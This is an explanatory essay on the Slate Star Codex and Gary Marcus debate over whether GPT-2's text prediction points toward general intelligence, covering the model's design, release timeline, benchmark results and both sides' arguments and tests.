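# Slate Star Codex, Gary Marcus and GPT-2: the argument over whether predicting text leads to general intelligence

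## GPT-2 and the order of events

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text, given what came before. OpenAI, an artificial intelligence laboratory in San Francisco, announced it in February 2019. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word using only text from millions of web pages, yet it could write passable short essays, answer some factual questions and attempt translations. The blogger Scott Alexander argued that a program has to learn a good deal about the world to predict text well, and that GPT-2 was therefore a crude early step toward general intelligence, the ability to handle a wide range of unfamiliar tasks about as well as people do. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed to GPT-2's mistakes in counting, keeping track of objects and drawing simple inferences, and concluded that the attempt to reach general intelligence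 through text prediction was failing.

### The two writers

Scott Alexander is the pen name of the American psychiatrist who wrote Slate Star Codex and, since 2021, has written its successor, Astral Codex Ten. By 2019 he had adopted the view that the brain is a prediction machine, which guesses what sense data it will receive next and builds a model of the world to improve its guesses. In *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?*, his first Slate Star Codex post on GPT-2, he gave the example of a chirping noise. Someone who forms the concept "bird" to explain the chirping can also predict that a winged animal is nearby and that the noise will stop if an arrow hits the animal. He added that it would be an exaggeration to say this is all the brain does.

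He had been more tentative about machines. In an earlier post on Slate Star Codex, which he warned was "random uninformed speculation", he asked how far the new image-recognising neural networks were from general intelligence. He suggested that an engineer would see the ability to categorise as one tool among many. On this view, a general intelligence might use it, as it might use an automatic theorem prover, but something would still have to want the theorems. He also presented an opposing view and did not treat the engineer's as settled.

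Marcus holds a doctorate in cognitive science and founded Geometric Intelligence, a machine learning company that Uber bought in 2016. He calls himself a nativist, meaning he thinks intelligence needs substantial inborn structure, such as built-in ways of representing objects. Empiricists think general learning from experience is nearly enough. His book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) argued that the popular neural networks of the time lacked the ability to apply a rule to any value of a variable, which human thought depends on. *Rebooting AI* (2019), written with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, made a related case against relying on deep learning alone. GPT-2 was therefore evidence on a question both men already had opinions about.

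### How GPT-2 works

GPT-2 is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic operations containing adjustable numbers called parameters. The largest version has about 1.5 billion of them. It is a transformer, a type of network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. OpenAI published the technical details with the announcement, in a paper by Radford, Wu and colleagues titled *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*.

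GPT-2 processes text as tokens. A common word is usually a single token, while a rare word is split into several, so a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens can represent any string. In the largest version, each token becomes a list of 1,600 numbers and passes through 48 layers. In every layer, the network calculates how much weight each position in the text should give to each earlier position, mixes in information according to those weights, and transforms the result. It then outputs the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The network can take in 1,024 tokens at a time, which is several hundred words, so a character named two pages back can still affect the next guess, unlike in older programs that guessed from only the last few words.

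OpenAI trained GPT-2 on WebText, a collection of web pages linked from posts on the forum Reddit. It used only posts that had earned at least three points from other users, which it took as a sign that somebody had found the page worth reading. After removing duplicates and all of Wikipedia, the researchers had slightly over 8 million documents and 40 gigabytes of text, with no links from later than December 2017. They also filtered out pages in languages other than English, though a little French remained inside English pages.

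Training consists of adjusting the parameters so as to reduce one number. For a text of N tokens s₁, s₂, …, s_N, that number is

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁)

where the sum runs over all the tokens, and p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁) is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token to which the model gave probability 1 adds nothing to L. One to which it gave a tiny probability adds a lot.

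To use invented numbers, a model reading the sentence "The dog barked." might give "dog" a probability of 0.02 after "The", "barked" 0.05 after "The dog", and the full stop 0.25 after that. With natural logarithms, the penalties are about 3.9, 3.0 and 1.4, which average 2.8. Doubling the probability of "barked" would cut its penalty to 2.3. But the probabilities after "The dog" must add up to one, so raising the probability of "barked" lowers that of other words. Over the whole of WebText, the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each word follows such an opening. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer is always the next word. The formula doesn't measure truth, so a falsehood that people write often gets a smaller penalty than a fact they seldom write down.

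A program can use a language model's predictions to produce text one token at a time. Suppose that after "The dog" the model gives "was" a probability of 0.20, "is" 0.10 and "barked" 0.05, and spreads the rest over thousands of other tokens. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, so it always picks "was". Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so it picks "was" in one run out of five and "barked" in one out of twenty. The program then appends the chosen token to the text, feeds the longer text back into the model and repeats the process, never revising an earlier token. Top-k sampling, a common compromise, draws from only the k most probable tokens. With k = 2 in this example, it picks "was" two times in three, "is" one time in three and "barked" never.

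Radford and colleagues used greedy decoding when they tested reading comprehension and translation, and top-k sampling with k = 2 for summaries. OpenAI also used top-k sampling for the sample passages in its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019). With sampling, one prompt (the text a user supplies) has many possible completions, and a completion on a web page is a single draw from them or the best of several. OpenAI was fairly candid about this in the announcement. It said that it had picked the passages by hand, that a good one took a few tries, and that even on subjects the training text covered heavily, such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*, the output was reasonable only about half the time.

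GPT-2's design was hardly new. OpenAI called it a direct scale-up of its predecessor GPT, with more than ten times the parameters and more than ten times the data. The researchers trained four sizes, and even the largest underfitted WebText, meaning that it had not yet learned all the regularities in that data. Further training was still lowering its error when they wrote the paper. Readers who expected bigger models to perform better could find encouragement in these results before anyone had built one.

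### Who could test what

OpenAI did not at first release the model it had announced. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI explained that people might use large language models to write misleading news, impersonate others or mass-produce abuse and spam. It therefore put out only the smallest of the four versions, and kept back the training text and the training code along with the rest. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, recount what followed: the second size in May, the third in August, and the full model nine months after the announcement. The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) dates that last step to 5 November. (The technical paper puts the four sizes at 117, 345, 762 and 1,542 million parameters. OpenAI later gave 124, 355, 774 and 1,558 million for the same models,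 and both sets of figures are still in circulation.)

Under agreements with OpenAI, groups at Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin got the larger versions before the public did. Their projects dealt with disinformation, extremist propaganda, bias and the detection of machine-written text, and none set out to examine whether GPT-2 could reason or keep track of a situation. Other people could test that on the public versions, and from May they could do so easily on TalktoTransformer.com, a website by the developer Adam King that completed any prompt a visitor typed in. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* lists the site's launch in its timeline and reports that more than five groups had replicated GPT-2 by August without publishing a full-sized copy. Students at Brown University later published a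 similar model. By November, when OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* completed the rollout, other developers had already put out larger language models.

| Date | Event | Largest official GPT-2 open to the public (parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2019 | OpenAI announces GPT-2 | 124 million |
| The following week | Alexander's two posts | 124 million |
| May 2019 | Second release; TalktoTransformer.com opens | 355 million |
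| August 2019 | Third release | 774 million |
| October 2019 | Marcus posts his first tests on Twitter | 774 million |
| 5 November 2019 | Full release | 1.5 billion |
| January 2020 | Marcus's essay in The Gradient | 1.5 billion |
| May 2020 | OpenAI describes GPT-3 | 1.5 billion |
| June 2022 | Alexander and Marcus answer each other directly | 1.5 billion |

The release schedule affected the evidence on both sides. In February the public could not run the large model, and the Civil War essay and the Tolkien battle that Alexander discussed came from OpenAI's hand-picked samples. Marcus ran his own prompts, but in October the largest version OpenAI had released to the public had half the parameters of the one that produced those samples. Unless he had special access or used an unofficial copy, he first tested a smaller model than the one Alexander had written about. OpenAI had released the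 full model by the time Marcus's essay appeared.

### A dispute in slow motion

The dispute was much more drawn out than the phrase "2019 exchange" suggests. Alexander published two posts on consecutive days in the week after the announcement. The first compared GPT-2's rambling stories to dreams. The second, "GPT-2 As Step Toward General Intelligence", introduced the theme of the dispute. In it he answered an unnamed machine learning researcher who had written to him that GPT-2 was a "brute-force statistical pattern matcher". Alexander replied that people also blend their experience into a slurry, only more finely. SSC Podcast (2019), an audio edition of the blog, lists the piece under 21 February. A month later he returned to the subject in *Gwern’s AI-Generated Poetry*, about verse that the independent researcher Gwern Branwen had generated with GPT-2. When imitating Alexander Pope, GPT-2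 wrote a first couplet in perfect style and then lapsed into gibberish. Only the smallest version of the model was public at that point.

Marcus joined the argument in October, when he posted on Twitter some simple counting prompts that GPT-2 had got wrong. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, attributed the errors to a quirk of numbers, which nobody had specifically trained the network to handle. In December Marcus debated the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and presented a small pilot benchmark at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. He made his full case in January 2020 in an essay, *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, in The Gradient, an online magazine about AI. The Next Web (2020) was reporting on it by the 27th.

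The essay mentions Alexander's blog once, in a passage on how famous GPT-2 had become. Alongside a feature in The New Yorker (2019) and a mock interview in The Economist, Marcus wrote that the popular blog "StatStarCodex" had featured it in a podcast, and he gave a slightly altered version of the second post's title. The blog's name is wrong, and the piece was a written post, though its audio edition may explain why Marcus called it a podcast. Marcus did not name Alexander there or address his arguments. He did answer Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had told The New Yorker that perfect prediction of the next word would amount to understanding, and Geoffrey Hinton, who had predicted that networks representing thoughts as lists of numbers would acquire common sense. No reply from Marcus to Alexander by name is known from 2019.

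According to Marcus and Davis (2020), OpenAI first described GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2, in May 2020, four months after Marcus's essay. Alexander later wrote that it came out eight months after the essay, which is too long. In their August article, *GPT-3, Bloviator*, Marcus and Davis judged GPT-3 as unfavourably as Marcus had judged GPT-2.

The two men did not address each other until June 2022, after Marcus praised a post by Alexander about the image generator DALL-E. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, Alexander tried the prompts from Marcus's January 2020 essay on a newer version of GPT-3, under the heading "Marcus vs. GPT, Round 1". Near the end of the post, he thanked Marcus for the praise and wrote that it felt good "to be noticed by him". Marcus replied the same month, and Alexander responded in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*.

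## The case that predicting text is a step toward general intelligence

Alexander never set his argument out as a list, but his two posts of February 2019 contain four premises:

1. Modelling language involves modelling the world that people use language to describe.
2. The brain is largely a prediction machine, so a program that learns by predicting does something like what people do.
3. GPT-2 acquired abilities that nobody programmed into it.
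4. The same method, with more data and computing power, should acquire more of them.

Someone who accepts all four could draw the modest conclusion that GPT-2 was a step toward general intelligence, because predicting text had already produced crude versions of some abilities that a general intelligence needs. A stronger conclusion would be that a large enough program of the same kind would be generally intelligent without any further invention.

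In titling his second post "GPT-2 As Step Toward General Intelligence", Alexander committed himself only to the modest conclusion. Some readers took him to mean the strong one. *GPT-2: what does it mean?* (2019), a blog post from that March, attributed to him the view that all intelligence is predictive modelling and that general intelligence is therefore, in some sense, a linear extrapolation of GPT-2. His claims about the brain had been more careful, though some passages of the second post lean toward the strong conclusion. By 2022, writing in Astral Codex Ten, he thought GPT had not settled whether statistical AI can do everything the brain does.

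### The Civil War and Middle-earth

In his first Slate Star Codex post on GPT-2, Alexander argues mostly by example that a model learns about the world by learning to predict text. A language model might begin with facts about words, such as how often texts on the American Civil War use "Confederate". He thought that in GPT-2 this knowledge had "flowered into a rudimentary understanding of how the Civil War worked".

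His evidence was one of OpenAI's samples, an essay on the causes of the Civil War. It mentions slavery, states' rights, secession, Gettysburg and the Confederate flag. It also sounds like a school essay, and a commenter said GPT-2 seemed to have responded to the words "homework assignment" in the prompt. But the essay relies heavily on Thomas Jefferson, who died in 1826, and credits him with a sentence that John Adams wrote in 1798. A program could produce such an essay by using only which names and phrases tend to appear together, so the essay is weak evidence that GPT-2 understood how the war worked.

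The Tolkien sample is more informative. The prompt had Legolas and Gimli advancing on the orcs. GPT-2 added Aragorn, Gandalf and Elrond, whom the prompt didn't mention, and brought in the Ring. It had the heroes win and give solemn speeches about remembering the day. Alexander called the big picture beautiful and the details a mess. Characters appear and vanish, the scene jumps from the battlefield to Frodo and Sam in Rivendell, and the story is inconsistent about whether there is one Ring or two.

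The story has other contradictions he didn't list. Gimli is among the first to charge, yet later he "had been in the thick of the battle but hadn't taken part in it". The morning mist clears and the day turns to dusk. The heroes remember the fight as both the first great battle and the last battle in Middle-earth.

Forgetting doesn't explain these mistakes, because the battle was short enough that all the earlier text was still available to GPT-2 as it wrote, and the contradiction about Gimli falls within a single clause. A more likely explanation is that the conventions of fantasy recur in thousands of texts, whereas whether Gimli fought in this battle is a fact about one story, which the program has to infer and then stay consistent with. In its announcement, OpenAI had listed similar "world modeling failures" among GPT-2's faults, giving the example of fires burning under water.

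*Recent advances in natural language processing* (2019), an essay later republished on the forum LessWrong, opens with a short version of the premise, which its author found in another writer's work. Modelling is transitive, meaning that if X models Y and Y models Z, then X models Z. People write "dogs are mammals" more often than "dogs are reptiles" because dogs are mammals, so language is a model of reality, and a program that models language would therefore model reality too. But each step can lose information, because people leave things out of what they write and a program may not learn everything they put in. For example, people write a great deal about battles but rarely mention that someone who fought in one took part in it.

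In *Meaningful*, a dialogue on his blog, Alexander has a child raise a more basic objection. Two children read an AI's sentence about boys splashing each other until they are soaked. One child thinks the AI now understands water. The other replies that it knows only how words relate to one another, and has no idea what water looks like or how it feels to be wet. Even if the second child is right, a program can learn the true fact that splashed people get wet and use it to predict the next sentence. Alexander's premise requires only that, and is much weaker than Sutskever's claim that perfect prediction would amount to understanding.

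### The careful plagiarist

The machine learning researcher who had called GPT-2 a "brute-force statistical pattern matcher" had a different objection, which was that it only blended up text from the internet and repeated it. Alexander answered in the second post by describing a series of plagiarists.

A very careless plagiarist copies a sentence word for word, such as "The mitochondria is the powerhouse of the cell." A more careful one changes "powerhouse" to "energy dynamo". An even more careful one restructures the sentence to start with "In cells" and end with the dynamos. The most careful one keeps only the concept and understands it well enough to express it in any words, which people no longer call plagiarism.

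Alexander thought GPT-2 wrote fantasy battles in this last way, by distilling the vast number it had read into a concept and building a new battle from that concept. He argued that people do the same with a more powerful brain.

Alexander then answered the objection that people have original ideas. Most fantasy novels, he wrote, are copies of Tolkien or of *A Song of Ice and Fire*. He argued that dull writers rework Tolkien into more of the same, while a writer of Tolkien's stature blends history, literature and human experience into a new genre. In his view, scientists find patterns in reality that nobody has seen before, and Einstein was very good at recognising them. Alexander insisted that he was trying to play down people rather than play up GPT-2.

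This works as an answer to the researcher, because if people also make new things by recombining what they have taken in, recombination can't by itself disqualify GPT-2. But it gives no positive reason to think that GPT-2 had concepts. It also uses "pattern" so broadly that Einstein counts as a pattern-recogniser, so calling GPT-2 one doesn't show how far its abilities are from his.

The plagiarist example also suggests a test. The first three plagiarists could get by with grammar and a thesaurus, but the fourth has to know which rewordings keep a sentence's meaning and which reverse it. *Does GPT-2 Understand Anything?*, a post on the same forum, describes an experiment that comes close to testing for this knowledge. The experiment used sets of four sentences. In one set, people do or don't need their air conditioner on a hot day, and do or don't need it on a lovely day. A program that understands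 what air conditioners are for should give the two sensible sentences higher probabilities than the two silly ones. GPT-2 did worse than chance. When it gave a sentence a high probability, it tended to give the opposite sentence about the same probability.

The test is slightly unfair to GPT-2, because its probabilities reflect what people write, and people rarely write that nobody needs air conditioning on a lovely day. Even so, judging by the result, GPT-2 is closer to the plagiarist with the thesaurus than Alexander's account of the battle scene suggests.

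### Tasks that nobody trained it for

Alexander used the word "faculties" for the abilities GPT-2 had picked up, such as counting from one to five, matching a word to its acronym and writing poetry. He considered reason another faculty, which AIs did not have yet but could learn. Counting to five is modest evidence for that, since numbered lists are common on the web. The technical paper has better evidence, with scores and baselines.

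Radford and colleagues explained why a next-word predictor might learn tasks. Engineers usually train a program for one task, to estimate p(output | input), the probability of an output given an input. A general system has to estimate p(output | input, task), because the right output for an English sentence depends on whether the user wants a translation or a summary. Ordinary language can express the task as well as the input, and web pages contain demonstrations that nobody intended as training material. In one passage from WebText, a man says he hates the word "perfume" and that it is somewhat better in French: "parfum". A model that has learned a little French will receive a smaller training penalty on that last word.

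The researchers tested GPT-2 zero-shot, meaning without training it on labelled examples of the task. They arranged each prompt so that a correct answer would be its natural continuation.

The researchers tested reading comprehension with CoQA, a collection of conversations about short documents. GPT-2 received the document, the conversation so far and the label "A:", and whatever it wrote next counted as its answer. It scored 55 on F1, a measure of how far the words of an answer overlap with those of a reference answer, where 100 is perfect. It matched or beat three of the four baseline systems, even though they had trained on more than 127,000 question-and-answer pairs. This was the best of GPT-2's four results, but the researchers saw signs that it used shortcuts, such as often answering a "who" question with just a name from the document.

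To test translation, the researchers showed GPT-2 several English sentences, each followed by an equals sign and its French version, and then an English sentence followed only by an equals sign. From English to French, GPT-2 scored 5 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. That was slightly worse than replacing each word with its dictionary equivalent. From French to English it scored 11.5, helped by its good command of English. Neither score is impressive, but the researchers were surprised that GPT-2 could translate at all, because their filter had left only about 10 megabytes of French in the training data, about 500 times less than other researchers commonly used for this kind of translation.

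OpenAI's researchers got GPT-2 to summarize news articles by putting "TL;DR:" after each one. The abbreviation stands for "too long; didn't read", and people on the web often write it before a summary. The results looked like summaries but mixed up details, such as how many cars were in a crash or whether a logo was on a hat or a shirt. On ROUGE, which measures overlap with a human summary, GPT-2 averaged 21.4, while three sentences picked at random from the article averaged 21.0. The random sentences scored higher than GPT-2 on the version of ROUGE that counts matching pairs of words. GPT-2's average fell by 6.4 points without the "TL;DR:", so it had learned what kind of text should follow the abbreviation, even though it was bad at producing it.

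GPT-2 gave the exact answer to factual questions 4.1% of the time. It correctly named Charles Darwin as the author of *The Origin of Species*, but wrongly answered that the state on Montana's western boundary is Montana. The probabilities it assigned to its answers were a fair guide to their reliability, and it got 63.1% right among the 1% of answers it was most confident of.

| Task and measure | GPT-2 | Simple or weaker comparison | Best specialised systems at the time |
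|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (F1) | 55 | Three of four trained baselines scored 55 or less | Approaching the human score of 89 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 11.5 | Several earlier systems trained without paired translations scored less | 33.5, also without paired translations |
| English to French (BLEU) | 5 | Word-by-word substitution scored slightly more | Not compared |
| Summarization (average ROUGE) | 21.4 | Three random sentences: 21.0 | 32.8 |
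| Factual questions (exact match) | 4.1% | Most common answer for each type of question: 1.0% | 30 to 50% |

Radford and colleagues called GPT-2's summaries rudimentary and wrote that its zero-shot performance was "still far from use-able" in practice. "Zero-shot" is also a loose description, because the prompts for translation and factual questions included worked examples. These examples didn't change GPT-2's parameters, but they did show what the task looked like. With those qualifications, the premise about untrained abilities holds up. GPT-2 had the beginnings of several skills that nobody had set out to give it, and in one of them it competed with systems trained for the task.

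The researchers also checked whether GPT-2 was copying, like Alexander's careless plagiarist, by searching the training data for eight-word runs that appeared in the test questions. On LAMBADA, a test that asks for the last word of a passage, leaving out every question with such an overlap lowered GPT-2's accuracy only from 63.2% to 62.9%. Verbatim copying therefore explains very little of that score, though the search would miss copying in which a few words were changed.

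LAMBADA was also Alexander's evidence that GPT-2 uses a whole text before guessing. The test consists of passages in which people need at least 50 tokens of context to find the last word. Earlier language models had scored 19%. GPT-2 scored 52.7%, or the 63.2% above once the researchers filtered out words that couldn't end a sentence. People score more than 95%. GPT-2 clearly used distant context, but a test of one missing word can't establish Alexander's further claim that it "forms an idea of where the discussion is going".

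### How much the brain comparison carries

Alexander argued that the brain is a predictor, starting with sentences such as "Luke, I am your ___", which readers complete before they notice a question. He observed that any network that can predict can also generate, and he thought people speak and write by prediction too. The dreamlike quality of the Tolkien scene seemed to him to confirm the likeness. The senses keep correcting the brain's predictions when someone is awake, but in a dream the predictions continue uncorrected, as GPT-2's do once it is writing past the end of the prompt.

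Alexander was much less sure why uncorrected prediction should produce dream logic, and offered three explanations. The neuroscientists Hobson, Hong and Friston propose that the sleeping brain simplifies its model of the world, an argument Alexander admitted he didn't understand. Machine learning researchers told him about network designs that have to hallucinate random information during training, which he didn't fully understand either. His third suggestion was that perhaps bad prediction machines simply sound like this, and a sleeping brain is running at 5% of capacity. This guess matters most for the argument about AI because it implies something testable, that better predictors should contradict themselves less.

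The modest conclusion hardly needs the comparison with the brain, because GPT-2 translated a little French whether or not brains work by prediction. The strong conclusion depends on the comparison far more. If prediction made people generally intelligent, then it can produce general intelligence, and a skeptic can no longer call the method hopeless in principle.

That inference requires that prediction be the main source of human intelligence, and Alexander had conceded that the brain does other things. It also requires that predicting text be enough like predicting sensations. In Alexander's example of the chirping bird, a person can shoot an arrow and find out whether the noise stops, while GPT-2 could only read what people had written about birds and arrows. *GPT-2: what does it mean?* raised two further differences. Evolution gave the brain distinct parts and wired the early stages of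 vision for their job before they received any images. People who write to influence others also have their own interests, which GPT-2 lacked.

Sarah Constantin questioned the comparison from the human side in *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*. She examined OpenAI's best-known sample, a news story about English-speaking unicorns discovered in the Andes, which OpenAI had chosen after ten tries. The story names the unicorns "Ovid's Unicorn" after their distinctive horn, although Ovid has nothing to do with horns, and in the next sentence it gives them four horns. Later it suggests that unicorns may have come from a meeting between a human and a unicorn, which requires a unicorn to exist already. Someone skimming can miss all of this. GPT-2 therefore matched people who aren't concentrating, which supports Alexander's low opinion of much human thought but leaves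 open whether concentrating is more of the same process or a different one.

According to *Generality*, a chapter of an online book about intelligence, researchers have since given chatbots psychological tests that expose the biases of quick, intuitive thinking. The chatbots tend to take the same shortcuts as people when they answer at once, but avoid many of the errors if they reason step by step. The chapter suggests that quick and careful thinking might be a single system, working in one step or several. If so, concentration could be prediction carried on for longer, and Alexander's comparison would apply to more of the mind than GPT-2's rambling suggested. But chatbots learn from human writing and could have absorbed human biases from it, so similar mistakes are limited evidence of a similar mechanism.

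### From GPT-2 to something larger

In the second post, Alexander used P ≠ NP to illustrate where the method might lead. This unproven conjecture holds that a computer can quickly check the answers to some problems but can't quickly find them. He imagined a text predictor with near-infinite computing power and training data, including many proofs. It would become extremely good at predicting the next step of a proof. The simplest model able to do that would probably share the structure of mathematics, or of mathematicians' brains. Given "P != NP" as a prompt, it would predict one step after another until it had a proof. Alexander's point was that it would still be a brute-force pattern matcher, and that intelligence at a high enough level is brute-force pattern matching.

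The example assumes "near-infinite" resources, so it concerns what prediction could do in principle. A reader can accept it and still doubt that any computer people could build would do the same. It also assumes that training would find the simplest model, but a patchwork of narrower tricks might predict most proofs nearly as well.

The web's supposed proofs of P ≠ NP were wrong, so a very good predictor of such documents would write a convincing wrong proof unless its training or prompt steered it toward correct ones. Longer proofs are also more likely to contain an error. If each step independently has a 99% chance of being right, a 200-step proof has about a 13% chance of being right throughout. A separate program could check every step, but the strong conclusion requires prediction to be sufficient by itself.

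The practical evidence that more resources would help came from comparing the four sizes of GPT-2. Radford and colleagues reported that performance improved across tasks in a "log-linear fashion", meaning that multiplying a model's size by a given factor brings a roughly constant gain. On factual questions, the largest model gave 5.3 times as many correct answers as the smallest, which could not beat a simple baseline. OpenAI reasoned that such tasks are part of general language modelling, so it expected more computation and data to bring further gains.

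The pattern was less regular on individual tests. On LAMBADA, the four models scored 46.0%, 55.5%, 60.1% and 63.2%, from smallest to largest. Each doubling in size added about 6 points between the two smallest models and about 3 between the two largest. On one vocabulary test taken from children's books, the second-largest model narrowly beat the largest. In 2019 a reader could reasonably expect a bigger model to do better, but results from four models gave little idea of how much better it would do or on which tasks.

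*larger language models may disappoint you*, a later essay on LessWrong, explains why the curve might mislead even if it continued. People could continue most sentences in more than one way, so the average penalty L from training can't fall to zero and can only approach a floor, the entropy of text. If most of the abilities people associate with general intelligence appear only when L is very close to that floor, a model could improve steadily for years without gaining them. What matters then is whether reaching them takes one more factor of ten in scale or a hundred. According to the essay, enthusiasts usually answer that the boost they hope for has already happened once, because GPT-3 was meaningfully smarter than GPT-2.

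GPT-3 had about 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2 and the same basic training task. In *Scaling hypothesis*, Gwern Branwen said it vindicated the idea that scale brings new abilities. He pointed in particular to its "meta-learning", the unpredicted ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt. Alexander had forecast that the same method would acquire more abilities, and within about fifteen months it did. He had not specified which abilities would come next, so the forecast's success did little to show whether reason would be among them.

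## Marcus's case that GPT-2 counts against learning from text alone

Marcus looked at much the same abilities as Alexander and asked what GPT-2 had failed to learn. In his January 2020 essay in The Gradient, he treated GPT-2 as a test of two older ideas about the mind. The philosopher John Locke held that intelligence comes almost entirely from experience, and Geoffrey Hinton held that a thought can be a list of numbers, with no need for symbols arranged in a structure. Marcus concluded that GPT-2's mistakes counted against both ideas.

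### An experiment on Locke and Hinton

Marcus traces nativism from Plato and Kant to the linguist Noam Chomsky and the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke. Chomsky holds that children are born with a universal grammar and know, without being aware of it, that sentences have a tree structure. In "The dog that chased the cat barked", "cat" is next to "barked", but the tree connects "barked" to "the dog". Spelke holds that the inborn structure includes ways of representing physical objects, such as the expectation that an object moves along a continuous path.

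Marcus thought that engineers could now test what Locke and Kant could only speculate about, by building a huge network, feeding it data and seeing what it learned. GPT-2 suited this test because OpenAI had built so little into it. It started with no nouns, verbs or syntax trees, and no notion of space, time or objects. Marcus accepted that no network is a completely blank slate, since each has an architecture and a learning procedure, but he thought GPT-2 came close.

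Hinton described these lists of numbers to the Guardian in 2015 as "thought vectors". His example was that subtracting the vector for France from the one for Paris and adding the one for Italy gives you Rome. He thought this could plausibly lead to something like human reasoning. GPT-2 works with vectors throughout and contains no explicit trees. Marcus wrote that if such a program could really converse and reason, it would vindicate Hinton and embarrass linguistics.

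Innate knowledge and symbols don't require each other. A network could start with a great deal of innate knowledge stored as vectors, or start with none and learn to use symbols. GPT-2 has little innate knowledge and no explicit symbols, so its failures can't by themselves show which lack caused them.

### What Marcus granted

Marcus began with the good news. He announced five strengths and then listed six:

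- GPT-2's sentences are almost always grammatical, and in small amounts often pass for a native speaker's.
- It is fairly good at staying on topic, so a passage about boats continues as a passage about boats.
- It keeps to the characters that the prompt introduces.
- It can answer some commonplace factual questions, such as what people call it when the moon blocks the sun.
- It learned all this from one algorithm and a great deal of text, without hand-written rules.
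- It copes with typos and missing words.

He was also struck that GPT-2 completed "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent" with "Greek". When he changed the city, it supplied Italian for Rome, Portuguese for Rio de Janeiro and Mandarin for Shanghai, although nobody had given it a database of cities and languages. In an article the following month, Marcus (2020) added the example of two soldiers who walk into a bar. GPT-2 had them spend all their money on drinks, which fits how people, bars, drinks and money are related.

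Marcus therefore accepted most of Alexander's premise that GPT-2 had acquired abilities nobody programmed into it, but he thought those abilities were much shallower than they looked.

### The mistakes

Marcus thought GPT-2's most serious fault was that it couldn't follow a simple sequence of events or reliably predict what might happen next. When he described putting two trophies on a table and then adding another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. When he described four plates with one cookie on each, it gave the total as 24. GPT-2 had learned that a number belongs in that place in the sentence, but to get the right number it would have had to keep count of the objects described.

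LeCun had dismissed Marcus's earlier counting examples as a quirk of numbers, so Marcus also wrote prompts without numbers. In some of them, the right answer was an animal or object that the prompt had already mentioned. GPT-2 was occasionally right but failed more often than not. It also had trouble with locations. In an example from the February article, someone drops clothes off at the dry cleaners and hasn't picked them up yet. When asked where the clothes are, GPT-2 answered "at my mom's house". The correct answer is in the prompt, and finding it requires only the knowledge that clothes stay where people leave them. Marcus had counted it as a strength that GPT-2 keeps to a prompt's characters, but this is evidently much easier than keeping track of what happens to them.

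Marcus also found GPT-2 weak on cause and effect, and warned against trusting it for medical advice. The Next Web's *Why the smartest AI is still dumber than a toddler* (2020) reproduced a test in which GPT-2 gave very bad advice on what to do after swallowing hydrochloric acid. This test is less pure than the one about the dry cleaners, because a program's answer could depend on whether it had read the standard advice somewhere.

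To test logical inference, Marcus told GPT-2 that every person in Springfield loves Susan and that Peter lives in Springfield. After the word "Therefore", one completion said that Peter discovered Susan was a ghost, and another said that he felt no love for her at all. Marcus also tried a transitive inference, giving the premises that A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C. GPT-2 concluded that A is bigger than B. Only Peter's lack of love contradicts its prompt. The ghost completion is compatible with the premises but doesn't follow from them, and "A is bigger than B" repeats a premise instead of drawing a new conclusion.

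Marcus then returned to cities and languages with five smaller places that he presumed people discuss less online. GPT-2 gave Creole for Mykonos, Spanish for Figueres, Cleveland and Trenton, and English for Hamburg. Marcus counted only Figueres as fitting the earlier pattern. Mykonos is clearly a mistake, but his count is harsh, because people from Cleveland seldom mention that they speak fluent English, and someone from Hamburg who is writing in English might well mention it.

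Marcus got better evidence by telling GPT-2 that a man came from Delphi and that Delphi is in Greece, then prompting it for the language the man most likely speaks. Three runs gave Greek, Latin and "Coptic Arabic". Sampling accounts for some variation, but a model that had firmly connected Delphi with Greece, and Greece with Greek, would hardly ever produce "Coptic Arabic".

Marcus had also tried to measure the problem with a pilot benchmark, which he presented at NeurIPS in December 2019. GPT-2's accuracy on it was about 20.6%. The dry cleaners question comes from that benchmark, so at least some of the items were short scenes followed by a question. Marcus described the benchmark as still in development, and in the essay he didn't report how many questions it had, how he marked the answers, or how people and other programs did on it.

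If Marcus marked each answer once as right or wrong, he asked at least 34 questions, because 7 out of 34 is the fraction with the smallest denominator that rounds to GPT-2's score of 20.6%. With only 34 questions, the range of uncertainty around that score would be about 10% to 37%. Any score in that range is poor if the other questions were as easy as the one about the dry cleaners. But a single total can't show which kinds of question GPT-2 got wrong most often, or whether it had improved on earlier programs.

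### Two studies of other programs

Marcus cited two systematic studies to support his view that GPT-2's reasoning was unreliable at best. Both tested BERT rather than GPT-2. BERT is a transformer from Google that learns mainly by guessing hidden words from the text on both sides of them. Since BERT also learns from text by prediction, the studies are relevant to Marcus's argument, but less directly than a reader of his essay would assume.

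*oLMpics* (Talmor, Elazar and colleagues, 2019) presents eight kinds of question that seem to require reasoning. For six of them, the researchers could test a program without further training by giving it a sentence with a missing word and checking which possible answer it assigned the highest probability. They compared BERT with RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but was tuned more carefully and trained on ten times as much data. The table gives the accuracy of the large version of each. Two of the researchers answered the questions to provide the human scores.

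| What the program has to work out | Guessing | BERT | RoBERTa | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two people is older | 50% | 50% | 98% | 100% |
| Which of two objects is larger | 50% | 52% | 84% | 100% |
| Whether "not" fits before a word, given a second word that may be its opposite | 50% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| What category two things share, such as a ferry and a floatplane | 33% | 53% | 45% | 85% |
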